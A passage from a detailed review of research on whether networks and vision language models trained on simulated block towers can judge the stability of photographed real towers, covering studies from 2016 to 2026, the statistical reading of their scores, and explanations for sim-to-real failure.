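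A bias toward one answer is not a good explanation either. If a model's answers have nothing to do with the towers, its expected score is at least the share of the rarer kind of tower. For bias to explain the score, at most about 31 of the photographs could have shown that kind, which would be very unusual for a random sample from a balanced set of 493.

But this model had not been trained to judge stability. It had learned by trial and error to move a block onto a tower, and it gave its moves as two whole numbers. When the researchers asked it whether simulated towers were stable, 5,770 of its 10,000 replies were not valid answers, and 74% of the rest were correct.

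Invalid answers can make a score confusing. For those simulated towers, the researchers gave 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for an invalid one. The model's average was −0.264, which the paper lists among "accuracies", although accuracy can't be negative. Counting the invalid answers as wrong would have given an accuracy of 31%, close to the score on photographs, though this may be a coincidence.

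The meaning of the 0.31 depends on which method the researchers used for the photographs:

| Treatment of invalid replies | An example that gives 0.31 | Accuracy among valid answers |
|---|---|---|
| Left out, or there were none | 31 right, 69 wrong | 31% |
| Counted as wrong | 31 right, 21 wrong, 48 invalid | 60% |
| Scored as −1 | 50 right, 31 wrong, 19 invalid | 62% |

An appendix lists scores for valid answers only, and it also gives 0.31 for this model on the photographs. If that score does exclude invalid replies, the model's valid answers were wrong more than two-thirds of the time. But all eight photograph scores in the appendix match those in the main text, and the appendix gives no count of invalid replies to photographs. Either this model gave a valid answer for every photograph, after failing to do so for most simulated towers, or invalid replies were handled the same way in both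 sets of scores.

If the researchers had already excluded invalid replies, the interpretation would also depend on the number of valid ones. With fewer than about 35, an accuracy of 31% could again be noise, but with more, the most natural explanation would be something like a reversed cue. Readers would need the raw replies, not just the published scores, to tell which explanation is right.

### What the 2025 scores support

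The 2025 study's below-chance scores could have come from noise, a bias toward one answer, or a cue that pointed to the wrong answer. We can't tell which without exact scores for each height and counts of stable and unstable towers.

The trade-off between accuracy on short simulated towers and accuracy on photographs of two- and three-block towers suggests that the low scores are not only noise. It doesn't show that a cue reversed, because a bias toward one answer that grew stronger with training on short simulated towers would produce the same pattern. The model trained on simulated towers of two to four blocks also agreed with people on the photographs slightly more than its accuracy alone would predict (κ = 0.10), so its judgments are unlikely to have been reversed across the whole set, though they could still have been for one height.

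The scores support the weaker claim that accuracy fell on the smaller real towers. The model's accuracy on short simulated towers was near 70% at the low end. If it were also right 70% of the time on photographs of two-block towers, it would score below 50% on a set of 23 only about 2% of the time. So a below-chance score is fairly good evidence that the model lost accuracy between simulation and photographs, even when it is poor evidence that the model was worse than guessing.

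The researchers could calculate balanced accuracy and the area under the ROC curve at every height without training another model, because they measured the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" for each photograph. They could also run the same models on the other 393 photographs.

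## How did earlier networks do on the same photographs?

Between 2016 and 2018, the best networks trained on simulated towers judged 67% to 75% of the real-tower photographs correctly. That is far above chance and at least as good as people, so the simulated training partly carried over. Some changes in training made no difference in simulation but moved the score on photographs by almost ten points.

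### The first networks

Lerer and colleagues kept 12,288 of their 180,000 simulations for testing and trained several convolutional networks on the rest. Two of these, GoogLeNet and ResNet-34, were standard networks for classifying images. The researchers replaced the last layer of each with a single output, the probability that the tower would fall, and trained the whole network on towers. They also designed their own network, PhysNet, which predicted both whether the tower would fall and where in the image each block would be up to four seconds later.

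| Network | Accuracy on simulated towers | Accuracy on photographs |
|---|---|---|
| PhysNet | 89.1% | 66.7% |
| GoogLeNet | 86.5% | 69.0% |
| ResNet-34 | 84.7% | 67.1% |
| GoogLeNet without pre-training | 86.5% | 59.2% |
| Simple formula applied to pre-trained GoogLeNet features | 65.8% | 62.5% |

With 493 photographs, each score has a standard deviation of about two points. The differences between PhysNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-34 could therefore be noise, but all three scored more than seven standard deviations above chance. Learning to predict the blocks' motion may have helped PhysNet in simulation, where it scored highest, but it gave no visible advantage on photographs.

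The scores for each height show where the networks lost accuracy:

| Network | Test images | Two blocks | Three blocks | Four blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | simulated | 92.6% | 86.7% | 82.3% |
| GoogLeNet | photographs | 69.6% | 69.8% | 69.9% |
| PhysNet | simulated | 94.5% | 87.9% | 84.7% |
| PhysNet | photographs | 66.1% | 65.5% | 73.2% |

Shorter towers were easier in simulation but not on photographs, so the networks lost 23 to 28 points on two-block towers and only about 12 on four-block ones. The vision language model of 2025 also did worse on short real towers than on tall ones. The cause is therefore probably not specific to vision language models or to Cubeworld.

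None of the 2016 networks in this comparison fell below chance at any height. The lowest score was 55.7% (64 of 115) on two-block towers, from a version of PhysNet trained only on towers of two and four blocks. That score is compatible with guessing.

(PhysNet's scores by height combine to 69.4% on photographs, 13 photographs more than its overall score of 66.7%. Lerer and colleagues don't explain the difference, but it could come from a separate training run.)

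The researchers also trained GoogLeNet without any four-block towers. Its accuracy on simulated four-block towers fell from 82.3% to 71.3%, but its accuracy on photographs of four-block towers fell only from 69.9% to 69.0%. There are too few photographs to rule out that training on simulated four-block towers improves accuracy on photographs by several points, but much of what the network gained from that training seems to have been useful only in the simulator.

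### Starting from photographs

Before training on towers, most of these networks had learned to classify photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures of everyday objects and animals. To find out whether this pre-training mattered, Lerer and colleagues trained another GoogLeNet from scratch on the same simulated towers.

The version without pre-training matched the pre-trained version in simulation, at 86.5%, but scored only 59.2% on photographs, against 69.0%, a difference of 48 photographs. One of the paper's reviewers for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) called this comparison "very interesting". It shows that accuracy in simulation can be useless for predicting how a model will do on photographs.

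The simple formula in the table also shows this effect. The researchers left the pre-trained GoogLeNet unchanged and used it only to convert each picture into features, which are numbers describing patterns in the image. They then fitted the formula, a logistic regression, to predict a fall from those features. On simulated towers, this method did 21 points worse than the GoogLeNet trained from scratch, but it did at least as well on photographs, with 62.5%.

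A likely reason is that features learned from photographs respond to edges and surfaces in much the same way whether a block is real or rendered. A network trained from scratch has processed only renderings, and nothing in its training keeps it from relying on patterns that appear only in renderings.

Another ICML reviewer noticed that the paper mentions no validation set, a separate set of examples for choosing settings such as the learning rate. If the researchers chose settings by looking at the simulated test scores, those scores would be too high. But with over 12,000 test examples, the effect should be small, and it could not explain a loss of about 20 points on photographs.

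### People and networks

Lerer and colleagues compared PhysNet with ten people, who practised on 50 examples with feedback and then judged 100 more without it. PhysNet beat all ten on simulated towers but was about level with them on photographs.

This is the basis for the paper's statement that the network's performance on real images is comparable to that of people. The statement is true, but people did not do well on these photographs. They were right on 67% of the two-block photographs and 62% of the three- and four-block ones, according to figures in a later paper by Wu, Lu and colleagues, *Learning to See Physics via Visual De-animation*. PhysNet was well above the human level on synthetic scenes and fell to about that level on photographs.

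PhysNet's answers also resembled people's. Lerer and colleagues measured human confidence as the share of people who predicted a fall, and compared it with the network's predicted probability. The correlation was 0.69 on photographs and 0.45 on simulated towers. Both figures are slightly higher than the correlations between human confidence and whether the towers fell, which were 0.60 and 0.41. PhysNet had never trained on human answers, so people and the network may have relied on some of the same visible features, such as how far a tower leans.

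PhysNet overestimated the stability of real towers. Its predictions of where the blocks would land also became blurred on photographs, a sign of uncertainty about how the tower would fall.

It is unclear how much this lean towards "stable" lowered PhysNet's score. The researchers also used ROC curves, which don't depend on the threshold, to compare PhysNet with people. On this measure, PhysNet's clear lead in simulation also disappeared on photographs. PhysNet may have become worse at telling stable towers from unstable ones. But people's judgments tracked the outcome more closely on photographs than in simulation, so part of the lost lead probably came from people doing better.

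### ShapeStacks

In 2018, Groth and colleagues found that a network can sometimes learn something useful about real towers from simulated ones without first learning from photographs, contrary to what the 2016 result had suggested.

The ShapeStacks dataset contains about 10,300 stacks of cubes and about 9,100 stacks of cuboids, cylinders and spheres. The stacks are two to six objects high, and half the stacks at each height are stable. Each unstable stack fails at exactly one contact, either because the centre of mass of the objects above it lies outside the contact area or because an object rests on a curved surface, which can't happen with cubes.

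The researchers trained networks on one part or the other. They used AlexNet, an early convolutional network, and Inception v4, a much larger descendant of GoogLeNet. During training, they randomly changed the pictures' colours and proportions, and cropped, flipped and slightly rotated them. They then tested every network on simulated stacks of all shapes and on the real-tower photographs.

| Network | Trained on | Simulated stacks, all shapes | Photographs |
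|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, from scratch | cubes | 60.5% | 65.5% |
| AlexNet, from scratch | cuboids, cylinders and spheres | 58.8% | 52.5% |
| Inception v4, pre-trained on ImageNet | cubes | 76.2% | 73.2% |
| Inception v4, pre-trained on ImageNet | cuboids, cylinders and spheres | 84.9% | 64.9% |
| Inception v4, from scratch | cubes | 77.7% | 74.7% |
| Inception v4, from scratch | cuboids, cylinders and spheres | 84.9% | 66.3% |

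Inception v4 classified 74.7% of the photographs correctly when trained from scratch on synthetic scenes of cubes. With ImageNet pre-training it classified 73.2% correctly, a difference within the noise. A network can therefore learn to classify real towers quite well without training on photographs.

Groth and colleagues attribute this to the variety of their stacks and to the random alterations. But Lerer and colleagues had also varied the backgrounds, lighting and camera, and had run far more simulations than Groth and colleagues, whose ShapeStacks dataset has 7,222 cube stacks for training, each rendered from 16 angles. The network was different too, and no experiment changed these things one at a time. So pre-training is not always necessary, but it is unclear what made it unnecessary here.

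In the table, Inception v4 scores three points lower on photographs than in simulation, but the two tests are not equivalent. Only 53% of the simulated test images show stacks of cubes, and this network was trained only on cubes. It could have averaged about 78% in simulation by scoring 90% on cubes and 64% on the other shapes, in which case its accuracy on cubes dropped 15 points on photographs. Groth and colleagues don't report its accuracy on simulated cubes alone.

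Training on cuboids, cylinders and spheres instead of cubes alone raised Inception v4's score on simulated scenes by seven to nine points but lowered its score on photographs by about eight. AlexNet lost 13 points on photographs. Groth and colleagues expected cube training to work best on the photographs because they show only cubes. The reasons the training stacks fall may also have mattered. Half of the unstable stacks in the set with curved objects fall because something rests on a curved surface, and a network that learns to spot cylinders and spheres can't use that skill on the photographs.

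But the network trained on these shapes could still handle cubes. When the researchers used their networks to choose where to place each object in simulated building tasks, it built taller towers than the network trained on cubes, even when all the objects were cubes. On photographs, the network trained on cubes did better. These results don't contradict each other, because choosing a safe place for a block is a different task from judging a random tower, but varying the shapes clearly doesn't have the same effect as varying their appearance.

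Groth and colleagues also checked which parts of a simulated picture affected the network's answer. They blurred one small patch at a time and recorded where blurring changed the predicted stability most. In 79.9% of unstable stacks, that point lay in the region around the object responsible for the failure and the first object to fall. A random point on the tower would lie there 59.0% of the time, because the region usually covers much of the tower. The network therefore used relevant parts of the picture more often than chance would explain, but only by 20.9 percentage points.

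### Reconstructing the scene before judging it

The networks described so far go directly from a picture to an answer. In 2017, Wu and colleagues built a system that first estimates where the blocks are and then runs a physics engine to predict what will happen to them. They called the method visual de-animation because it turns an image back into the kind of scene description a computer could have drawn it from.

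To judge a photograph, the system first separates the blocks by colour, which is easy because each real cube is painted a different colour. This produces a silhouette of each block, with no texture or shading. A convolutional network then estimates each block's 3D position and rotation. The system combines the blocks into one scene, removes duplicates, and simulates the scene in a physics engine to predict whether the tower stays up.

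The researchers trained the convolutional network in two stages, both on synthetic scenes. The first stage used 10,000 images labeled with block positions. The second used another 100,000 images, labeled with whether each tower was stable but not with block positions. For each of these images, the system made 16 guesses at the positions, drew the silhouettes each guess would produce, and simulated the guess in the physics engine. Training made guesses more probable if their silhouettes matched the image and their outcomes matched the label.

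| System | Photographs, two blocks | Three blocks | Four blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 67% | 62% | 62% |
| PhysNet | 66% | 66% | 73% |
| GoogLeNet | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Visual de-animation, first stage only | 73% | 74% | 72% |
| Visual de-animation, both stages | 76% | 76% | 74% |
| Visual de-animation, no three-block towers in training | 76% | 76% | 72% |

The full system was right on 75% of the photographs, only five points more than GoogLeNet. It had most of that advantage after the first stage, when it had trained on only 10,000 images. Leaving three-block towers out of training did not change its accuracy on them, as expected, since a physics engine can simulate any number of blocks. However, Groth and colleagues later matched the system's score without a physics engine.

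Perhaps more surprisingly, the system was wrong on a quarter of the photographs. It used a ready-made physics engine, so its mistakes must have come mainly from the estimated positions, or from differences between the wooden cubes and the engine's perfect ones. It is hard to tell from a single camera angle how far one block stands in front of another. A model can therefore do badly on these photographs without having learned the wrong physics.

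Wu and colleagues don't report the system's stability judgments on simulated towers, so we can't calculate how much accuracy it lost on the photographs. The system also separates the blocks using colour filters suited to these particular cubes, so it would need another method for a tower of plain wooden blocks.

### Stacking real blocks with a robot

Visual de-animation combined simplified pictures with a physics engine, so its score doesn't show how much each contributed. In an earlier experiment, *Visual Stability Prediction and Its Application to Manipulation*, Li, Leonardis and Fritz (2016) simplified the pictures without adding an engine. They wanted a robot to use a network trained only on simulated structures to add a block to a real structure without knocking it over.

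The researchers generated 16,000 scenes with 4 to 14 blocks and used half of them for training. They used VGG Net, a network pretrained on ImageNet. In simulation it was right on 93% of the simplest scenes, which had four equal blocks in a single layer. But when they first tried it on pictures of real blocks, it did no better than random guessing.

So pre-training on photographs was not enough either. The simulated scenes probably made transfer to photographs harder, because the lighting never changed and the blocks were deliberately given no distinguishing colours, to make their outlines hard to see. Lerer and colleagues had varied both the lighting and the colours.

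Li and colleagues solved the problem by removing the differences in appearance. They converted every simulated picture into a mask, in which each pixel records only whether it belongs to the structure or the background, and retrained the network on the masks. For real scenes, they photographed the empty background first and subtracted it from the picture of the blocks to get the same kind of mask. In simulation, the network did about as well with masks as with full pictures, so colour and shading had added little or nothing to its accuracy there. But they had apparently ruined its judgments of real blocks.

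The test used six structures built from blocks, each made of six wooden Kapla planks taped together. For each structure, a program generated 14 possible placements of one more block, nine lying flat and five upright. The network predicted whether each of the 84 placements would hold, and the researchers tested each one by hand. They report an accuracy of 78.6%.

Li, Leonardis and Fritz (2017), in a shorter paper with the same title, list the results for each structure. Only 36 of the 84 placements were stable, so a model that always answered "unstable" would have been right 57% of the time. The listed accuracies add up to 64 correct judgments, or 76%, slightly fewer than the overall figure implies. Both scores are well above 57%, but they are weaker evidence than 84 independent judgments would provide, because many placements differ only in where the block sits along the same structure.

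The robot, a two-armed Baxter, then tried the placements that the network had judged stable, with up to three attempts at each. It completed 25 of the 36 placements that were really possible. It didn't try any on the sixth structure because the network had judged them all unstable, although four would have held.

These structures were all one layer deep and stood at a fixed distance from the robot, so an outline contained nearly everything that mattered. A mask would be much less informative if some blocks stood behind others. Later work has developed other ways of making simulated training carry over to the real world that discard less of the picture.

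### Newer models have not done better

The vision language models of 2025 and 2026 are far larger than any of these networks and have processed many more photographs, but they have not improved on the older results. In *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?*, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model trained on labelled simulated towers judged 97% of new simulated towers correctly, but only 59% of the photographs. Ten years earlier, GoogLeNet had judged 69% of the photographs correctly, though it reached only 86.5% in simulation.

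With 100 photographs, the plausible range for the newer model is 49% to 68%, so it may not be as far behind as it looks. Its training towers were also easier to judge. *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?* describes them as stacks of two to four blocks in which only the top block is displaced. If the rest of the stack is straight, only the top block's contact with the one below can fail first, so a model can get every such tower right by measuring one offset. The towers in the photographs can fail at any level.

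Schulze Buschoff and colleagues did displace blocks throughout the tower, but they rendered every scene in the same grey room and trained on 10,000 pictures. The 2016 networks trained on about 168,000 simulations with varied backgrounds and lighting. Training also adjusted all the parameters of those older networks, but only small adapters in the 2025 models. Any of these differences could explain why a large model trained on so many photographs did worse than GoogLeNet, and the published experiments don't separate their effects.

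## Does learning by trial and error carry over better than learning from labels?

Learning by trial and error carried over to photographs about as well as learning from labels. In *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?* (ICML 2026), Can Demircan and three researchers from the 2025 study trained two copies of a vision language model to judge simulated towers, one by trial and error and the other from correct labels. The first copy then judged 60% of 100 photographs of real towers correctly and the second 59%, while people average 65.6%.

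The researchers also trained models to move blocks, to test whether they would learn anything about stability that carried over to other tasks. Sometimes a little did, but neither trial and error nor learning from labels was reliably better.

### Why practice might teach more

Many psychologists think that children learn how the world works by acting on it. The broad version of this idea is that intelligence emerges as an agent senses its environment and moves around in it, which Smith and Gasser call the embodiment hypothesis in *The Development of Embodied Cognition*. *Active Motor Training Has Long-term Effects on Infants’ Object Exploration* cites a classic experiment in which kittens with no visual experience learned to guide their actions better when they controlled what happened to them.

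Some evidence also concerns physics in particular. In *Intuitive experimentation in the physical world* (Bramley, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2018), people tried to work out a hidden property of a physical system. Those who could interact with it drew more accurate conclusions than those who only watched, and in some contexts they also did better than people who watched replays of someone else's actions. In *Children's active physical learning is as effective and goal-targeted as adults'* (2022), 101 children aged 4 to 10 and 24 adults used a touchscreen to infer objects' relative masses or the forces between them. Active learners again did better than passive ones.

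But Ullman and colleagues (2018) point out that observation is often enough without action. And Serino and Ossmy (2025), in *Toward a Causal Science of Early Play?*, note that most of the evidence about young children's play is descriptive or correlational. For example, children who play with blocks a lot may also have parents who talk to them more. In one of the few randomised trials, eight weeks of daily block play, compared with book reading, improved eight-month-olds' perception of shapes but not their sense of number.

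*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) offered a separate reason for optimism about trial and error. It compared supervised fine-tuning, which uses correct answers, with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and receives rewards. In one navigation task, the researchers trained models to answer with compass directions and tested them with directions such as "left" and "right". Reinforcement learning raised the share of correct steps under the new rule from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning cut it to 1.3%. Reinforcement learning also worked better under changes in appearance, such as red playing cards after training on black ones.

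### Four tasks with blocks

The researchers used two sets of simulated pictures. In one, only the top block of each tower is shifted to the left or right. In the other, a loose block lies on the floor beside a tower of one to three cubes. The camera angle and block size never change, so that a model can learn how distances in the picture correspond to real ones.

| Task | Picture | Answer |
|---|---|---|
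| Judging stability | displaced top block | "Yes" (stable) or "No" |
| Moving the top block | displaced top block | a whole number from −600 to 600, for left or right |
| Moving the side block | block on the floor | a whole number from −600 to 600, for left or right |
| Lifting the side block | block on the floor | two whole numbers, one for sideways and one for up |

A correct stability judgment earns 1 point, a wrong one 0 and an invalid one −1. For sideways moves, the reward depends on the distance d between the block's final position and the best one:

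reward = 20·exp(−d²) if the tower stands

reward = 2·exp(−d²) − 2 if it falls

The term exp(−d²) is 1 when the block is exactly in place and shrinks towards zero as the block gets further away. If d is measured in block widths, a top block that ends up 0.49 widths off centre still stands and earns 15.7, but one 0.51 widths off centre falls and earns −0.5. An answer that isn't a valid number earns −5. The lifting task uses the same formulas with d measured in both directions, and adds penalties for putting the block below the floor or inside the tower.

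This is a very limited form of interaction. The model gives one answer per picture, and its only feedback is the reward. It receives no images of the tower it has built or of that tower falling.

### How the two kinds of training differ

The main model was Qwen3-VL-8B. As in the 2025 study, the researchers trained only small adapters, this time for 10,000 steps.

For trial and error, they used group-relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model produces 16 answers to the same picture, and a program calculates the reward r for each. The method then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

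advantage = (r − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative one less probable. For example, if a group had four answers instead of 16, the rewards might be 19, 11, −1 and −1. Their average is 7 and their standard deviation is about 8.5, so the advantages are 1.4, 0.5, −0.9 and −0.9. The model becomes more likely to repeat the first two answers, especially the first. If every answer in a group earns the same reward, the model learns nothing from that picture. GRPO also limits how much one update can change the probability of an answer.

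In supervised training, the model receives the picture with the best answer, such as the exact number that centres the block, and training makes that answer more probable. This is more efficient than trial and error because the model doesn't have to find the right move itself first. But the model also never tries a bad move, so it gets no information about which moves make a tower fall.

The difference between learning by trial and error and learning from labels almost disappears for a yes-or-no question. If "Yes" earns nothing, the right answer must have been "No", so the reward reveals the label. A model that learns stability judgments by trial and error also doesn't act on anything. The scores of 60% and 59% on photographs therefore compare two training algorithms. Only the block-moving tasks test whether acting helps.

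### Transfer between tasks

Both methods worked well on the tasks they trained for, but the skills mostly did not carry over to other tasks. Each cell below lists the score for trial and error, then the score for labels.

| Trained on | Tested on stability (maximum 1) | Tested on moving the top block (maximum 20) | Tested on moving the side block (maximum 20) | Tested on lifting the side block (maximum 20) |
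|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging stability | 0.943 / 0.969 | 10.6 / 12.2 | −0.4 / −0.4 | −0.7 / −0.8 |
| Moving the top block | 0.788 / 0.624 | 20.0 / 20.0 | −0.2 / −0.3 | −0.5 / −0.6 |
| Moving the side block | 0.503 / 0.596 | 0.0 / −0.1 | 20.0 / 20.0 | 3.7 / −5.0 |
| Lifting the side block | −0.264 / 0.506 | 0.8 / −0.2 | 5.4 / 19.3 | 19.9 / 15.8 |

The most informative comparison is between moving the top block and judging stability, because both depend on how far the block is off centre. Judging stability also requires knowing the offset at which the block falls, although the researchers describe the offset itself as the only variable either task requires. In the moving task, a model can earn the reward of 20 every time by centring the block, without knowing that threshold.

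Trial and error provides some information about the threshold, because the reward drops sharply as soon as a tower falls. We would therefore expect it to do better here than learning from labels, and in the table it does, scoring 0.788 against 0.624. But one sentence in the paper's text also gives 0.624 for trial and error, which would remove the advantage. That sentence may repeat the wrong number by mistake. The discrepancy matters because this is the clearest result in favour of the researchers' hypothesis.

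(The February 2026 preprint contains other mismatches. For lifting the side block, the text gives 17.3 for trial and error and 19.9 for labels, so it reverses the order in the table. It also gives 0.969 for both methods on stability.)

Even 0.788 would not be due entirely to moving blocks, because Qwen3-VL-8B judged these simulated towers better than chance before any of this training. The researchers describe the improvement as slight.

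In the opposite direction, models trained on stability scored 10.6 and 12.2 for moving the top block. Doing nothing could score almost as much, so these results are weak evidence that half of the skill carried over. If half the towers are already stable and d is in block widths, a model that always answers 0 averages between about 7 and 10, because it gets a large reward for each stable tower.

The clearest failure to carry over is between the two sideways tasks. Models that were perfect with the side block scored about zero with the top block, whether they had learned by trial and error or from labels. Both tasks require a number that moves a block to the centre, and the side block just has further to go, so a model that had learned how pixels correspond to distances should be able to do both.

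Some low scores reflect the format of the answers more than the physics. The label-trained model that could move the side block scored −5 at lifting it, the lowest possible reward, so all its answers must have been invalid. It had presumably learned to give one number and kept doing so when the task required two. After learning to lift the side block by trial and error, the model often gave two numbers when asked for one, and earned only 5.4. Even its valid answers averaged 12.8, well below the label-trained model's 19.3.

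### Results on photographs

The researchers asked all eight models whether the towers in the photographs were stable:

| Trained on | Trial and error | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Judging stability | 60% | 59% |
| Moving the top block | 57% | 53% |
| Moving the side block | 52% | 55% |
| Lifting the side block | 31% | 57% |

The models trained to move blocks scored between 52% and 57%, apart from the 31%, which may partly reflect invalid answers. Guessing could easily produce any of the scores between 52% and 57%. After training on the top block, trial and error may have had an advantage on simulated towers, but it shrank to four photographs out of 100.

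A sample this small could have hidden a real difference. If two models make unrelated mistakes, the gap between their scores has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The test can rule out the possibility that practice with blocks makes photographs easy, but not a gain of five or ten points. The comparison with people is uncertain too, because the human average is within the margin of error for a score of 60%.

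Two other models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and the much larger Qwen3-VL-32B, also could not judge stability in the photographs after the researchers trained them to move the top block. Qwen2.5-VL-7B did poorly on the photographs even after training on stability judgments.

### Does the model have the information it needs?

A model might contain the right information without using it in its answers. To check this, the researchers examined Qwen3-VL-8B's activations, the numbers each layer computes as the model processes a picture. They trained simple linear classifiers, called probes, to predict from these numbers whether the tower was stable, and other linear probes to predict the offset of the top block. They used 600 pictures and tested each probe on pictures left out of its training. The probes could use only visual information, because the model processes the image before the question.

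Stability and offset were already easy to read with probes throughout the base model, before any training on towers, and neither training method changed this much. The researchers had expected trial and error to make both easier to read from the later layers. The base model's own stability judgments were far less accurate than the probes'. The researchers conclude that the model has the competence to solve the tasks but doesn't turn it into good answers.

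They also point out a problem that weakens that conclusion considerably. The pictures are so uniform that a few pixels along the horizontal centre line may reveal whether a tower is stable. A probe that finds those pixels would succeed with almost any network that preserves the details of the image, even if the network represents nothing about stability.

One could test this by training the same kind of probe directly on the pixels. If it did equally well, the results would show only that the model's activations still contain the information in the image. One could also apply the probes to activations from photographs, where a probe that relies on the exact position of a few pixels should fail.

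The researchers also mapped what the models attend to in a picture, but the maps were noisy and showed no reliable change after training.

### Learning the second task faster

Better evidence of shared knowledge comes from an experiment with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The researchers trained it to move the top block, then gave it up to 100 steps of supervised training on stability. If moving blocks had taught it something useful, it should learn to judge stability faster than a model without that earlier training.

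The untrained model needed 25 steps to match random guessing, while every version that had learned to move blocks from labels did better than guessing within five. Part of this head start came from having already learned the answer format. But after 100 steps, the untrained model also gave only valid answers, and it was still less accurate.

The benefit depended on how the model had learned to move blocks:

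| Steps of training on moving blocks | Stability accuracy after learning from labels | Stability accuracy after trial and error |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 77.8% | 74.9% |
| 4,000 | 84.4% | 69.5% |
| 6,000 | 82.9% | 74.5% |
| 8,000 | 80.6% | 65.9% |
| 10,000 | 80.0% | 58.8% |

So the models learned something that applied to both tasks, even though Qwen2.5-VL-7B showed no transfer between them without the extra training. Learning from labels prepared it better than trial and error did, and the gap grew as training on blocks went on. The researchers had predicted nearly the opposite. The comparison somewhat favours labels, because the second stage was also supervised and the label-trained models simply continued with the same kind of training.

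### Did the training settings cause the failure?

The researchers varied the training to see whether different choices would help:

- They continued trial-and-error training to 48,000 steps. The model specialised even more, and lost the little transfer it had shown from lifting the side block to moving it.
- They made the adapters smaller, with ranks of 1 and 8 instead of 16, in case the larger ones made it too easy to specialise.
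- They froze the vision encoder, so that training on simulated pictures couldn't alter how the model processes images.
- They let the model write out its reasoning before answering.

None of these changes produced transfer to other tasks. But all four checks used Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which also transferred less than Qwen3-VL-8B under the standard settings. The frozen encoder would be most worth testing on photographs, because a model that keeps its original visual abilities might cope better with real images, but the published comparison covers only the simulated tasks.

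Group sequence policy optimization, another reinforcement learning algorithm, gave Qwen3-VL-8B much the same pattern of transfer as GRPO. Any advantage trial and error gave this model did not extend to the larger Qwen3-VL-32B, which did better with labels. The larger model improved somewhat at judging stability after supervised training on moving the top block, but not after trial and error.

Training on two tasks didn't help either. Qwen2.5-VL-7B learned to move the side block and then to judge towers with a displaced top block. It still couldn't move a top block, even though it had practised sideways moves and processed pictures of displaced top blocks. The model trained by trial and error could still move the side block after learning the second task, apart from some trouble with the format, whereas the supervised model quickly forgot how. Mixing the two tasks during supervised training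 largely prevented this forgetting.

### Why the expected advantage may have been too optimistic

Later work has challenged the finding that made reinforcement learning look promising. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, found that much of the apparent weakness of supervised training comes from using the same instructions for every example. Models then stick to the meanings they learned, even when new instructions change those meanings. This could explain the 1.3% that Chu and colleagues found, since a model that keeps answering "north" when it should answer "left" will almost always be wrong. Lin and colleagues' supervised models matched or beat reinforcement learning when the training examples included more varied instructions and written-out reasoning.

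When both methods train on the same questions, reinforcement learning also gets more data, because it samples many answers to each one. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) reports that supervised training generalises about as well once it uses the same total number of sampled answers. In the block experiments, GRPO produced 16 answers per picture and still had no consistent advantage, so having fewer samples than supervised training can't explain that result.

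The block experiments also leave out much of what may make acting useful to people. Bramley and colleagues' active learners did better because they chose actions that revealed something hidden. The block pictures already show everything that decides the outcome, so experimenting would reveal nothing new. The supervised models also had an unusual advantage because they were given perfect moves, while someone who watches another person play also sees the mistakes.

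The researchers mention that they used only three models and relatively little data, and that the benefits of interaction might appear only over long sequences of actions. Zhang, Zhuo and colleagues (2026) use richer environments in *IPR-1*. They assembled more than 1,000 games that differ widely in appearance, to study whether agents can learn physical reasoning from experience and apply it to games they haven't played. They report that existing models overfit to visual details and therefore struggle with the underlying physics.

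## Why does a model that succeeds in simulation fail on photographs?

The most likely reason is that models learn to use details of simulated pictures that photographs don't share. No experiment has shown this directly for the real-tower photographs, because a photograph differs from a rendered picture in several ways at once. There are four main explanations, and more than one could be true:

| Explanation | What it predicts |
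|---|---|
| The model relies on a shortcut | It fails wherever the cue and the right answer come apart, even in simulation |
| It can't make out the blocks in photographs | It also gets simple questions about the photographs wrong, such as which way a block overhangs |
| Real blocks behave differently from simulated ones | Even a perfect application of the stability rule fails on some real towers, mostly those close to tipping |
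| Narrow training overwrote general visual features | The model gets worse at other questions about photographs as training goes on |

### Local and global stability

The clearest evidence that networks use shortcuts to judge a tower's stability comes from simulation. In *Scrutinizing and De-Biasing Intuitive Physics with Neural Stethoscopes*, Fuchs, Groth and colleagues (2019) tested whether a network assesses each block separately or the tower as a whole.

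A tower is called locally stable if every block, taken alone, would balance on the block below it. It is globally stable if it satisfies the stability rule, which accounts for everything above each contact, so only global stability determines whether the tower stands.

A tower can be locally unstable and still stand. In the counterbalanced tower with cubes centred at 0, 0.6 and 0.2, the middle cube overhangs too far to balance alone, but the top cube's weight keeps the tower standing.

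Fuchs and colleagues made 4,000 simulated towers, 1,000 for each combination of local and global stability, and rendered each from 16 camera angles with random colours, textures and lights. A network that checks blocks one at a time would get every answer right on the "easy" towers, where local and global stability agree, and every answer wrong on the "hard" towers, where they disagree.

Three versions of Inception v4, the network that had done best on the real-tower photographs in the ShapeStacks study, were trained to predict global stability. One trained on all the towers, one on easy towers only and one on hard towers only. The cube positions below illustrate each kind of tower but don't come from the study.

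| Example | Each block alone | Whole tower | Trained on all | Trained on easy | Trained on hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.1, 0.2 (easy) | stable | stands | 99% | 98% | 35% |
| 0, 0.6, 0.7 (easy) | unstable | falls | 97% | 97% | 66% |
| 0, 0.35, 0.75 (hard) | stable | falls | 94% | 65% | 67% |
| 0, 0.6, 0.2 (hard) | unstable | stands | 94% | 68% | 34% |
| Average | | | 96% | 82% | 51% |

The network trained on all towers was right 96% of the time, so it could detect the blocks and learn something close to the true rule. It was still wrong on 6% of hard towers, compared with 2% of easy ones. Fuchs and colleagues attribute this difference to local stability, although hard towers may also be closer to tipping.

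After training on easy towers alone, the network was right on about 98% of new easy towers but only 66% of hard ones. The true rule and the local one fit its training data equally well. If it had learned only the local rule, it would have scored close to zero on hard towers, so it must also have learned something about the tower as a whole. It would get this score if it followed the local cue on about a third of the hard towers and judged the rest correctly.

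### The scores below 50%

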